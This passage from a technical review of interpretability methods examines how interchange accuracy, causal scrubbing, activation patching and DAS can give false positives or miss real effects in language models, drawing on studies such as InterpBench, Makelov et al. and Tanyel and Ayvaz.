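*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) already reported both kinds of measure in studying whether a language model picks the right verb form. Its main measure was the probability of an error, which can change even when the model still prefers the same form. An appendix also counted changed preferences, using only sentences where the model had preferred the wrong form. An intervention that changed no preferences would therefore have scored zero. The actual intervention moved the preference to the correct form in up to 30% of cases.

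*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that normalised recovery can be interpreted only if its denominator is positive and not too small. Hindupur and colleagues use a similar ratio for the larger-number task and treat its denominator as only a rough scale.

The ratio can fail badly on the price task. If the base price is below the bounds and the source price is above them, both runs answer No, but swapping in the source run's lower check should give Yes. Suppose Yes trails No by 4 logits in the base run and by 3.8 in the source run. The denominator is then 0.2, and a successful patch that puts Yes 2 logits ahead has a recovery of 3,000%. If Yes trailed by 4.2 logits in the source run, the same patch would have a recovery of −3,000%. The ratio makes sense only when the source run favours the expected answer. Even then, a few pairs with small denominators can dominate an average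 of the individual ratios. *Whose Effect Is It?* avoids this by dividing the average effect by the average distance between the runs.

Even with a sound denominator, a larger effect isn't always better evidence. The same paper cites a learned direction for sentiment that scored 109.8% on a logit-difference measure, where patching the whole state scored 100%. A logit difference also compares only two tokens, so a patch could bring Yes level with No while making an unrelated word the top answer.

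Keep pairs need a different comparison because the base answer and the expected answer are the same token. In a Yes/No task, the researcher can record the base answer's lead over the other answer, which the patch should barely change. With more possible answers, the researcher can compare the whole output distribution before and after the patch.

*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) uses whole distributions in this way to decide which locations to test. For each pair, it calculates how much a swap changes the causal model's output and how much a patch changes the network's output probabilities. It then matches variables to the locations with the most similar pattern of changes. A no-effect location has a pattern of zeros, which agrees with the causal model on keep pairs but not on change pairs, so the location is clearly distinct from a good match.

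A location that leaves the output unchanged can still look better than one with a strong but unrelated effect. The method measures similarity by squared distance, and a pattern of zeros is closer to the target than a large pattern in an unrelated direction. Chang and colleagues add a variant of the matching that can leave irrelevant locations unmatched. They still use interchange accuracy to choose the strength of the final intervention and to report the results, so the floor matters again there.

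Continuous measures and answer counts can also rank the same candidates differently. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of same-sized circuits that automated methods had found in language models. They scored each circuit by KL divergence, which measures how far its output probabilities are from the full model's, and counted how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of comparisons, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL score reproduced fewer answers. Scores based on logit difference and probability difference had the same problem.

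The researchers treat the answer count as the standard, so these reversals don't show that the count is the better measure of a mechanism. But the gaps were sometimes large. In a year-comparison task, when zeros replaced the signals outside the circuit, 53% of comparisons between altered versions of a published circuit were reversed. The favoured version reproduced the correct behaviour 26 percentage points less often on average.

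### Gains and losses that cancel in causal scrubbing

Averaging can hide opposite changes in a continuous measure, just as it does in interchange accuracy. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows this for causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis by replacing a model's internal values with values from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the replacements should not change the average loss, so an unchanged average counts as support.

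In the simplest example, the inputs are two bits and the correct label is their XOR. The model is bad at the task and always returns the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Under this hypothesis the first bit is irrelevant, so causal scrubbing replaces it at random:

| Input | Correct label | Model's output | Original loss | Average loss after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
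| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *Average* | | | *0.5* | *0.5* |

The loss changes by half a point on every input, but the average stays the same. In the experiment, the scrubbed loss was 0.51, and the difference is probably due to sampling. A completely wrong hypothesis therefore passes the test if only the average is considered.

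This model does no better than random labels, so the study adds a more realistic case, in which a model adds up a list of numbers but its result is always 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that the model ignores it. Replacing the last number at random leaves the error at 2 in half of cases, reduces it to 0 in a quarter, and raises it to 4 in a quarter. The average error is still 2, well below the 6 for random labels.

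Both examples depend on the model's mistakes. A model with zero loss cannot improve on any input, so no gains can offset increases in loss on other inputs. The study's other experiments fit this. For a graph that added four digits without error, the scrubbed loss rose as the hypotheses became more wrong. Interchange accuracy lacks this protection. Even if the model answers every base input correctly, its unpatched output is wrong on every change pair, so a patch always has room for gains there that can offset its losses on keep pairs. At the partly effective location above, 300 of 1,000 outputs changed without affecting the score.

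The study recommends looking at the loss on individual samples instead of the average. Reporting keep and change accuracy partly does this for interchange tests, because it scores the pairs where a correct model can only gain separately from the pairs where it can only lose.

### Counting false positives in networks with a known circuit

The best way to find out how often a score is misleading would be to test it on networks whose algorithm is already known. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, built 86 small transformers for this purpose. For 85 of them, the researchers started with programs that a tool called Tracr had compiled into transformers. Compiled transformers have unusual weights, most of them zero, so the researchers trained new, more realistic networks to carry out the same algorithms. The remaining network follows a simplified version of a circuit that other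 researchers had found in GPT-2.

The training had two requirements besides correct answers. Each variable in the algorithm was assigned to particular attention heads or MLPs, and swapping one of these components between inputs had to change the output as the algorithm predicts. Swapping any other component had to leave the output unchanged. The researchers trained the 16 main networks until they met both requirements on 100% of validation pairs. The second requirement was needed because, in networks trained without it, components outside the intended circuit often affected the output.

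InterpBench therefore supplies many locations that are known to have no effect when swapped. A researcher could count false positives by testing each location against each variable and recording how many exceed a chosen score. For swaps of whole components, the count can be calculated without running the test. Every component outside the circuit would score 1 − *c*, so for a variable with a change rate of 25%, they would all score 75% and be false positives at a cutoff of 70%. Each would have a change accuracy of zero.

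A count for trained subspaces would be more informative, because its result isn't known in advance. InterpBench's training only ensures that swapping a whole irrelevant component leaves the output unchanged. Swapping a subspace within that component could still change the output if the rest of the component normally cancels the subspace's effect. DAS might find such a subspace, and the share of irrelevant components where it does would be a real false positive rate.

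No one appears to have published such a count for interchange accuracy. Gupta and colleagues used the benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits, and they suggest evaluating DAS as future work, using networks trained at the level of subspaces. Later studies have made similar comparisons of circuit-finding methods. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports averages of 0.44, 0.54 and 0.85 wrongly included connections per network for three methods. All three missed far more true connections than they wrongly included.

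The closest work on the reliability of a score is by Geng and colleagues, who altered the known circuits in ten InterpBench networks without changing the circuits' size. They then compared altered circuits with one another, using signals from other prompts as replacements. In 0.7% to 16.3% of cases, depending on the network, KL divergence gave the better score to the circuit that reproduced fewer answers. These are errors in ranking circuits, so they don't show how often interchange accuracy would lead researchers to accept an irrelevant location.

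A low false positive rate on InterpBench would also be limited evidence about other networks. The InterpBench networks are very small, each performs a single task, and they were trained on the same kind of swap that an interchange test uses. When Gupta and colleagues instead set components to zero, some components outside the circuit affected the output.

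## Unchanged answers with a real effect, and changed answers without one

In the InterpBench networks, swapping some components between inputs had no effect, but setting them to zero changed the output. A patch's effect on the answer therefore doesn't show whether the network uses the patched location, in the sense that the state there contributes to the answer in unpatched runs.

| | The patch changes the answer | The patch leaves the answer unchanged |
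|---|---|---|
| The network uses the location | Correctly detected | Missed, for example because another location makes up for the patch |
| The network doesn't use the location | Wrongly detected, because the patch creates an effect that ordinary runs lack | Correctly ruled out |

Reporting accuracy separately for keep and change pairs doesn't solve either problem. Change accuracy can be zero at a location the network uses, and accuracy on both kinds of pair can be 100% at a location it doesn't use.

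### Two copies of the same information

Suppose a network has to say whether a price is above a bound. It stores the result at two locations, and later layers answer Yes if either copy is true. In ordinary runs the copies always agree, so it makes no difference that the network combines them with an OR. It does make a difference when a patch replaces only one copy:

| Base price | Source price | Expected output | Either copy swapped alone | Both copies swapped |
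|---|---|---|---|---|
| above | below | No | Yes | No |
| below | above | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the base price is above the bound, swapping either copy alone doesn't change the answer, because the other copy is still true. Researchers who tested only such pairs would find two locations with no effect, although the network's answer depends entirely on them. If half the change pairs go in each direction, each copy has a change accuracy of 50%, and swapping both together raises it to 100%.

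With three copies and a majority vote, the direction no longer matters, because the two unpatched copies always outvote the patched one. Each location therefore has a change accuracy of zero, and its interchange accuracy equals the floor. A logit difference would reveal the copies if each added its own amount to the score, but not if only the result of the vote affected the score.

### Interaction effects in GPT-2

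Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, break the effect of a patch down into a part that runs through the patched component and a part that depends on the rest of the network. They use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt, and they patch in both directions:

pure indirect effect = output of the corrupted run with the clean state − output of the corrupted run

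natural indirect effect = output of the clean run − output of the clean run with the corrupted state

interaction = natural indirect effect − pure indirect effect

In the OR example, Yes counts as 1 and No as 0, and we assume the clean price is above the bound. Putting one true copy into the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1, so the pure effect is 1. Putting one false copy into the clean run doesn't change the output, so the natural effect is 0 and the interaction is −1. If the network needed both copies to be true, the pure effect would be 0, the natural effect 1 and the interaction +1.

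The researchers measured these effects for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the name that appears only once. The output was the logit difference between the right and the wrong name, and the corrupted prompts contained no repeated name. Earlier work had identified a circuit of 26 heads for this task and described what they do, which made it possible to check the rankings:

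| Heads | Rank by pure effect | Rank by natural effect |
|---|---|---|
| Head 9 in layer 9, which copies the right name to the output | 1 | 12 |
| Four backup heads that behave similarly | 4 to 12 | 15 to 128 |
| Nine heads that help detect the repeated name | 19 to 139 | 2 to 26 |

The first head has a pure effect of 2.58 and an interaction of −2.28, so its natural effect is only 0.29. Patching a corrupted state into the clean run would make this head look like a minor contributor. Patching a clean state into the corrupted run hides the heads that help detect the repeated name, because the rest of the corrupted run has no repeated name.

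A negative interaction does not show which other heads make up for the patch. Three of the four backup heads had about the same effect after the heads that normally copy the name were disabled. Their effects should have grown if they were standing in for those heads, as had seemed likely for all four. The effect of a different backup head, whose own interaction was small, rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

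Groups of heads also interact. Patching all 26 heads of the circuit with corrupted states lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads contributed 1.44 towards the right name when the circuit was intact, but they contributed towards the wrong name when it was patched, so patching them as well raised the logit difference by 1.08.

Similar prompts reduce the problem. The rank correlation between pure and natural effects was 0.996 in a subject-verb agreement task where the two prompts differ in a single word, compared with 0.15 for the name task in GPT-2 medium. But similar prompts can also hide parts of the circuit. When the researchers only exchanged the two names, the two rankings agreed much better in GPT-2 small (0.92), but none of the four heads of one known type still ranked among the top 26 by natural effect.

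Compiled networks are a poor place to look for interactions, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically none in 99 of the 129 compiled programs in the InterpBench repository.

### When patching and ablation disagree

Redundancy can also make every location look decisive. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) compares patching with ablation in an idealised network where each component adds a number to a score and the sign of the total determines the answer. Patching a component changes the total by the difference between its source and base contributions, while ablating it removes its base contribution regardless of the source.

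In his construction, each of two or more components contributes −0.5 on the base input and +1 on the source input. This is the case with two components, where a positive total means Yes:

| Run | First component | Second component | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | No |
| Source | +1 | +1 | +2 | Yes |
| First component patched | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Yes |
| First component ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | No |

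Patching either component changes the answer, but ablating either one does not. A researcher who used only one of these methods would call both components decisive or both dispensable, depending on the method.

Under the same formulas, ablation can instead change the answer while patching leaves it unchanged. Suppose a component contributes −2 on both inputs and everything else adds up to +1 on the base. Patching replaces −2 with −2, so the total stays at −1, while ablation raises it to +1 and changes the answer. The answer depends on this contribution, but an interchange cannot reveal that because the contribution is the same in both runs.

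These formulas are exact only if the contributions are additive. Khemais also trained small transformers on synthetic tasks and tested 39 ablations. The more the components interacted, the worse the idealised network predicted the result (rank correlation −0.83).

### Swapping several locations together

The direct way to handle redundancy is to swap several locations at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and the total number of subsets has 44 digits. The researchers who first described the name circuit found its backup heads by disabling groups of heads they already suspected of doing the same job. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest automating this grouping by function, but for now a complete search is impractical for large models.

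Testing each location in a different context takes less computation. Researchers can patch in both directions, or first swap one other location and then measure the added effect of swapping the location of interest. In the OR example with a base price above the bound, swapping the first copy alone doesn't change the answer, but swapping it after the second copy does. Swapping one other location first also works for a majority vote among three copies, but not among five, because three unswapped copies still form a majority.

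Joint swaps can also copy too much. If two prompts have the same length and a patch replaces the states at all token positions in one layer, the network gives the source's answer, whatever variables it uses. A joint swap is therefore informative only on pairs where the expected answer differs from the source's.

### A pathway that ordinary runs leave inactive

A patch can also produce the expected answer through a part of the network that plays no role in ordinary runs. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argue this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using a toy network that returns its input number. Of its three hidden neurons, the first and third each hold a copy of the input, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third.

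The first neuron is *disconnected*, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, because it could change the output but never varies. Only the third carries the number from input to output. Now take 1 as the base and 5 as the source, and swap the direction halfway between the first and second neurons:

| Run | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Output |
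|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Halfway direction swapped | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Third neuron swapped | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The base and source differ along the halfway direction only because of the first neuron. Moving the state along that direction also raises the second neuron from 0 to 2, which adds 4 to the output. The swap therefore gives the expected output on every pair, although the third neuron still holds the base's number. DAS is trained on the output, so its training doesn't favor the third neuron.

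The paper argues that this should be common in the MLPs of language models. The hidden layer of an MLP has many directions that its output weights map to zero, and some of them are likely to vary with any given feature in the MLP's input. A learned direction can combine one of these with a dormant direction. The same mechanism might explain why researchers can sometimes edit a fact by changing weights in a layer where the fact does not seem to be stored.

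The two directions in the toy example could also count as two real signals that normally cancel. Swapping the halfway direction raises the output by 4, and swapping the direction at right angles to it, within the plane of the first two neurons, lowers the output by 4. Makelov and colleagues accept that such pairs can exist but consider it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains one.

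In their GPT-2 experiment on the name task, swapping a learned direction in one MLP lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while swapping the MLP's whole state raised it by 8%, according to figures cited in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They did consider another direction, found in the main state passed between layers, a faithful representation of the name's position. They checked its role with further experiments on the mechanism and argued that directions in that state are less prone to the illusion.

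### The reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". Its first objection concerns the test for detecting an illusion. The test splits a direction into a part that doesn't affect the output of the next weights and a part that does, then swaps only the second part. If the effect drops sharply, the original direction counts as illusory.

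Wu and colleagues apply this test to the toy network's third neuron, which both sides regard as the obvious right answer. The output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the part of this neuron's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping only this part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test classifies this neuron as an illusion too. Wu and colleagues argue that a faithful representation will usually have some component that the later weights cancel out, because the inputs determine how states vary, and this variation need not align with those weights.

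They also consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP directions in the name task had an interchange accuracy of at most 4.2%, while GPT-2 got 91.6% of the prompts right. They would call such a result a failure to find any relevant structure. A falling logit difference can exaggerate the effect. If a patch lowers the correct name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves, but the model still prefers the same name.

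Wu and colleagues object that the experiment on facts trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Many directions could make a model return one particular answer, so the result is little evidence of how the model retrieves facts in general. If someone demonstrated the effect convincingly, Wu and colleagues would see it as evidence of latent causal structure in the network.

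The counterexample shows that the splitting test is unreliable, but it doesn't make the halfway direction part of the toy network's ordinary computation, because the second neuron is 0 for every input and becomes 2 only after the patch. It is less clear how often this matters for interchange accuracy in real models, because the published MLP example changed few answers. Atticus Geiger, a co-author of the reply, also became a co-author of the 2024 conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

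An unusual internal state doesn't settle the matter either. Every input to the toy network gives the first and third neurons the same value. The halfway swap breaks this pattern, but so does swapping the third neuron, which gives the neurons values of 1, 0 and 5. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites Grant and colleagues (2026), who distinguish between harmless departures from a network's usual states and departures that activate hidden pathways. The size of a patch doesn't separate the two, because swapping one direction never moves the state further than replacing the whole state would.

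### Non-linear maps on untrained networks

More flexible learned maps can create effects much more easily. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible non-linear function. When they repeated the original DAS experiments with it, interchange accuracy was over 80% in networks with random weights. On the name task, it reached 100% in randomly initialised language models. They also found near-perfect maps for the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

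An untrained network can preserve information about its input. If every input produces a different state, a flexible enough map can compute the variable from that state and then rewrite the state so that the network gives the expected output. Sutter and colleagues prove that unrestricted maps can perfectly match any network to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The proof assumes, roughly, that different inputs remain distinguishable inside the network and that its hidden states can produce every possible output.

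A higher floor would not reveal the problem with these results. In the untrained network from the Alpaca study, trained subspaces reached 69% by pushing the output toward a default answer. A score of 100% on varied pairs, however, means that the output follows the variable, but leaves open whether the network or the map computes that variable.

Restricting the maps to rotations rules out this general result, but it can miss information that a network stores in a non-linear form. The researchers see no principled way to choose between these risks. Simpler maps became enough for a perfect match as the Pythia models trained, which may be a clue.

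### Comparing a learned part with the whole state

A rotation can also create effects that the network does not normally produce. In the preprint *Whose Effect Is It?*, Toygar Tanyel and Serkan Ayvaz (2026) propose whole-state patching as the reference for learned effects, because it requires no training and transfers everything the network has computed at the location. If patching a learned part of the state has a larger effect than patching the whole state, the rest of the state must counteract part of that effect.

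The smallest example has two coordinates. From base to source, the first rises by 1 and the second stays the same. The log odds of the source's answer rise by 1 for each unit increase in either coordinate.

| What the patch transfers | Change in first coordinate | Change in second coordinate | Effect on log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Direction halfway between the change and the readout | 0.854 | 0.354 | 1.207 |
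| The rest of the state | 0.146 | −0.354 | −0.207 |

The *readout* is the direction in which the log odds rise fastest, here at 45 degrees to the change in the state. The extra effect of patching along the halfway direction comes from changing the second coordinate, which is the same in both inputs. If the output depended only on the second coordinate, as in the toy network's dormant pathway, patching the whole state would have no effect, but patching along the halfway direction would still have an effect of 0.5.

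If θ is the angle between the average change and a readout direction that all pairs share, the largest effect of a single direction is, to a first approximation,

largest effect / whole-state effect = ½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

At 45 degrees the formula gives 1.207, as in the example. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last state before the output, which gives about 3.3. Patching the whole state at this location has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input.

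The training objective determines how much of this range a learned direction uses. Cross-entropy, the usual objective for DAS, keeps rewarding a larger effect until the model is almost certain of the expected answer. Across 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, DAS directions at the last state had a larger effect than the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-state effect. Directions trained to match the whole-state effect had effects that differed from it by a median of 3%.

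### Effects where whole-state patching finds none

The results at earlier layers matter more for heatmaps. Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped up to 78 tasks in six models with at most about a billion parameters. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations where the base and source runs could differ.

To allow for redundancy, they also swapped each location together with one other region of the same layer, measured what the location added, and kept the larger of the two effects. DAS still exceeded this stronger reference at 15,998 locations. The reference showed no significant positive effect at 4,630 locations, but DAS showed one at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input, and nine in ten were below 43%.

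DAS also had significantly higher accuracy than whole-state patching at 8,800 of the 16,489 locations where it had the larger effect. At those 8,800 locations, DAS made the model prefer the source's answer in a median of 33% of pairs, compared with 16% for whole-state patching. The base and source answers differ in these pairs, so keep pairs cannot explain the higher accuracy.

Much of the extra effect comes from changes in attention, which determines how much each token position takes in from earlier ones. A learned direction can make the last position attend to a location that it attends to very little in either ordinary run. Holding attention at its values from the unpatched base run cut DAS's total excess over whole-state patching by 58%, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its total effect.

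These are their results in Qwen2.5-0.5B for a movie review that calls the film "sweet" and says the reviewer "cherished" it. An effect of 1 equals the effect of replacing the whole input.

| Location | Whole state, stronger reference | DAS | DAS with attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
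| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last state before the output | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Whole-state patching has a smaller effect at "cherished" in layer 10 than at either location at "sweet". A heatmap of DAS effects alone would make "cherished" look more important. At the last state, holding attention fixed makes no difference, because the answer is read directly from that state.

### The three-step check and its limits

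Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for every learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location, alone and together with one other region of the layer. Take the larger effect, with its uncertainty.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
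3. If the learned effect is clearly above zero but the reference is not, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. The whole check needs at most five patched runs per test pair.

A direction can pass the check and still be the wrong one. In the toy network, the halfway direction raises the output from 1 to 5, the same as replacing the whole state, so the ratio is 1 even though the effect runs through the dormant neuron. In GPT-2, the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole state, but the excess alone doesn't prove that this direction is wrong.

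Whole-state patching can also miss locations that the network uses. In the majority vote among five copies, swapping one or two copies leaves the output unchanged, so the reference would be zero at each location even though the network uses all five. The maps also patch only the last token of a region, so they can miss an effect that runs through its earlier tokens.

The check compares effects on the log odds of the source's answer, so its reference is not an upper bound on every interchange accuracy. For example, replacing everything about a city in RAVEL's pairs changes attributes that should stay the same, so a subspace that carries only the continent should score higher than the whole hidden state.

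The measurements cover only models without instruction tuning, and at the earlier layers they cover only single directions. The preprint is recent, so other groups have had little time to test whether the numbers hold for larger subspaces and other kinds of model.

### Inputs that are always equal

A direction that passes all these checks can still fit two causal models equally well. Suppose every prompt states a price twice, once on a label and once on a receipt, and the two always match. One causal model stores the label's price and compares it with a bound, and the other does the same with the receipt's price. Both predict the same answer on every prompt and the same output whenever a researcher swaps the stored price. Each location therefore has the same interchange accuracy under both causal models, and no choice of pairs from these prompts can show which price the answer depends on.

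Researchers need prompts in which the two prices differ. Swapping only the label's tokens before the first layer has the same effect as writing such a prompt, so it also tests the network on a prompt outside the original set. MIB's multiple-choice pairs solve a similar problem by changing the option letters separately from their positions.

The result may still not single out one price. Suppose the network averages the two prices, each 5.00 in the base input and 9.00 in the source input, and answers whether the average is above a bound of 8.00. Swapping either price alone gives an average of 7.00, so the answer stays No. Swapping both gives 9.00 and changes the answer to Yes. With a bound of 6.00, either swap alone would change the answer.
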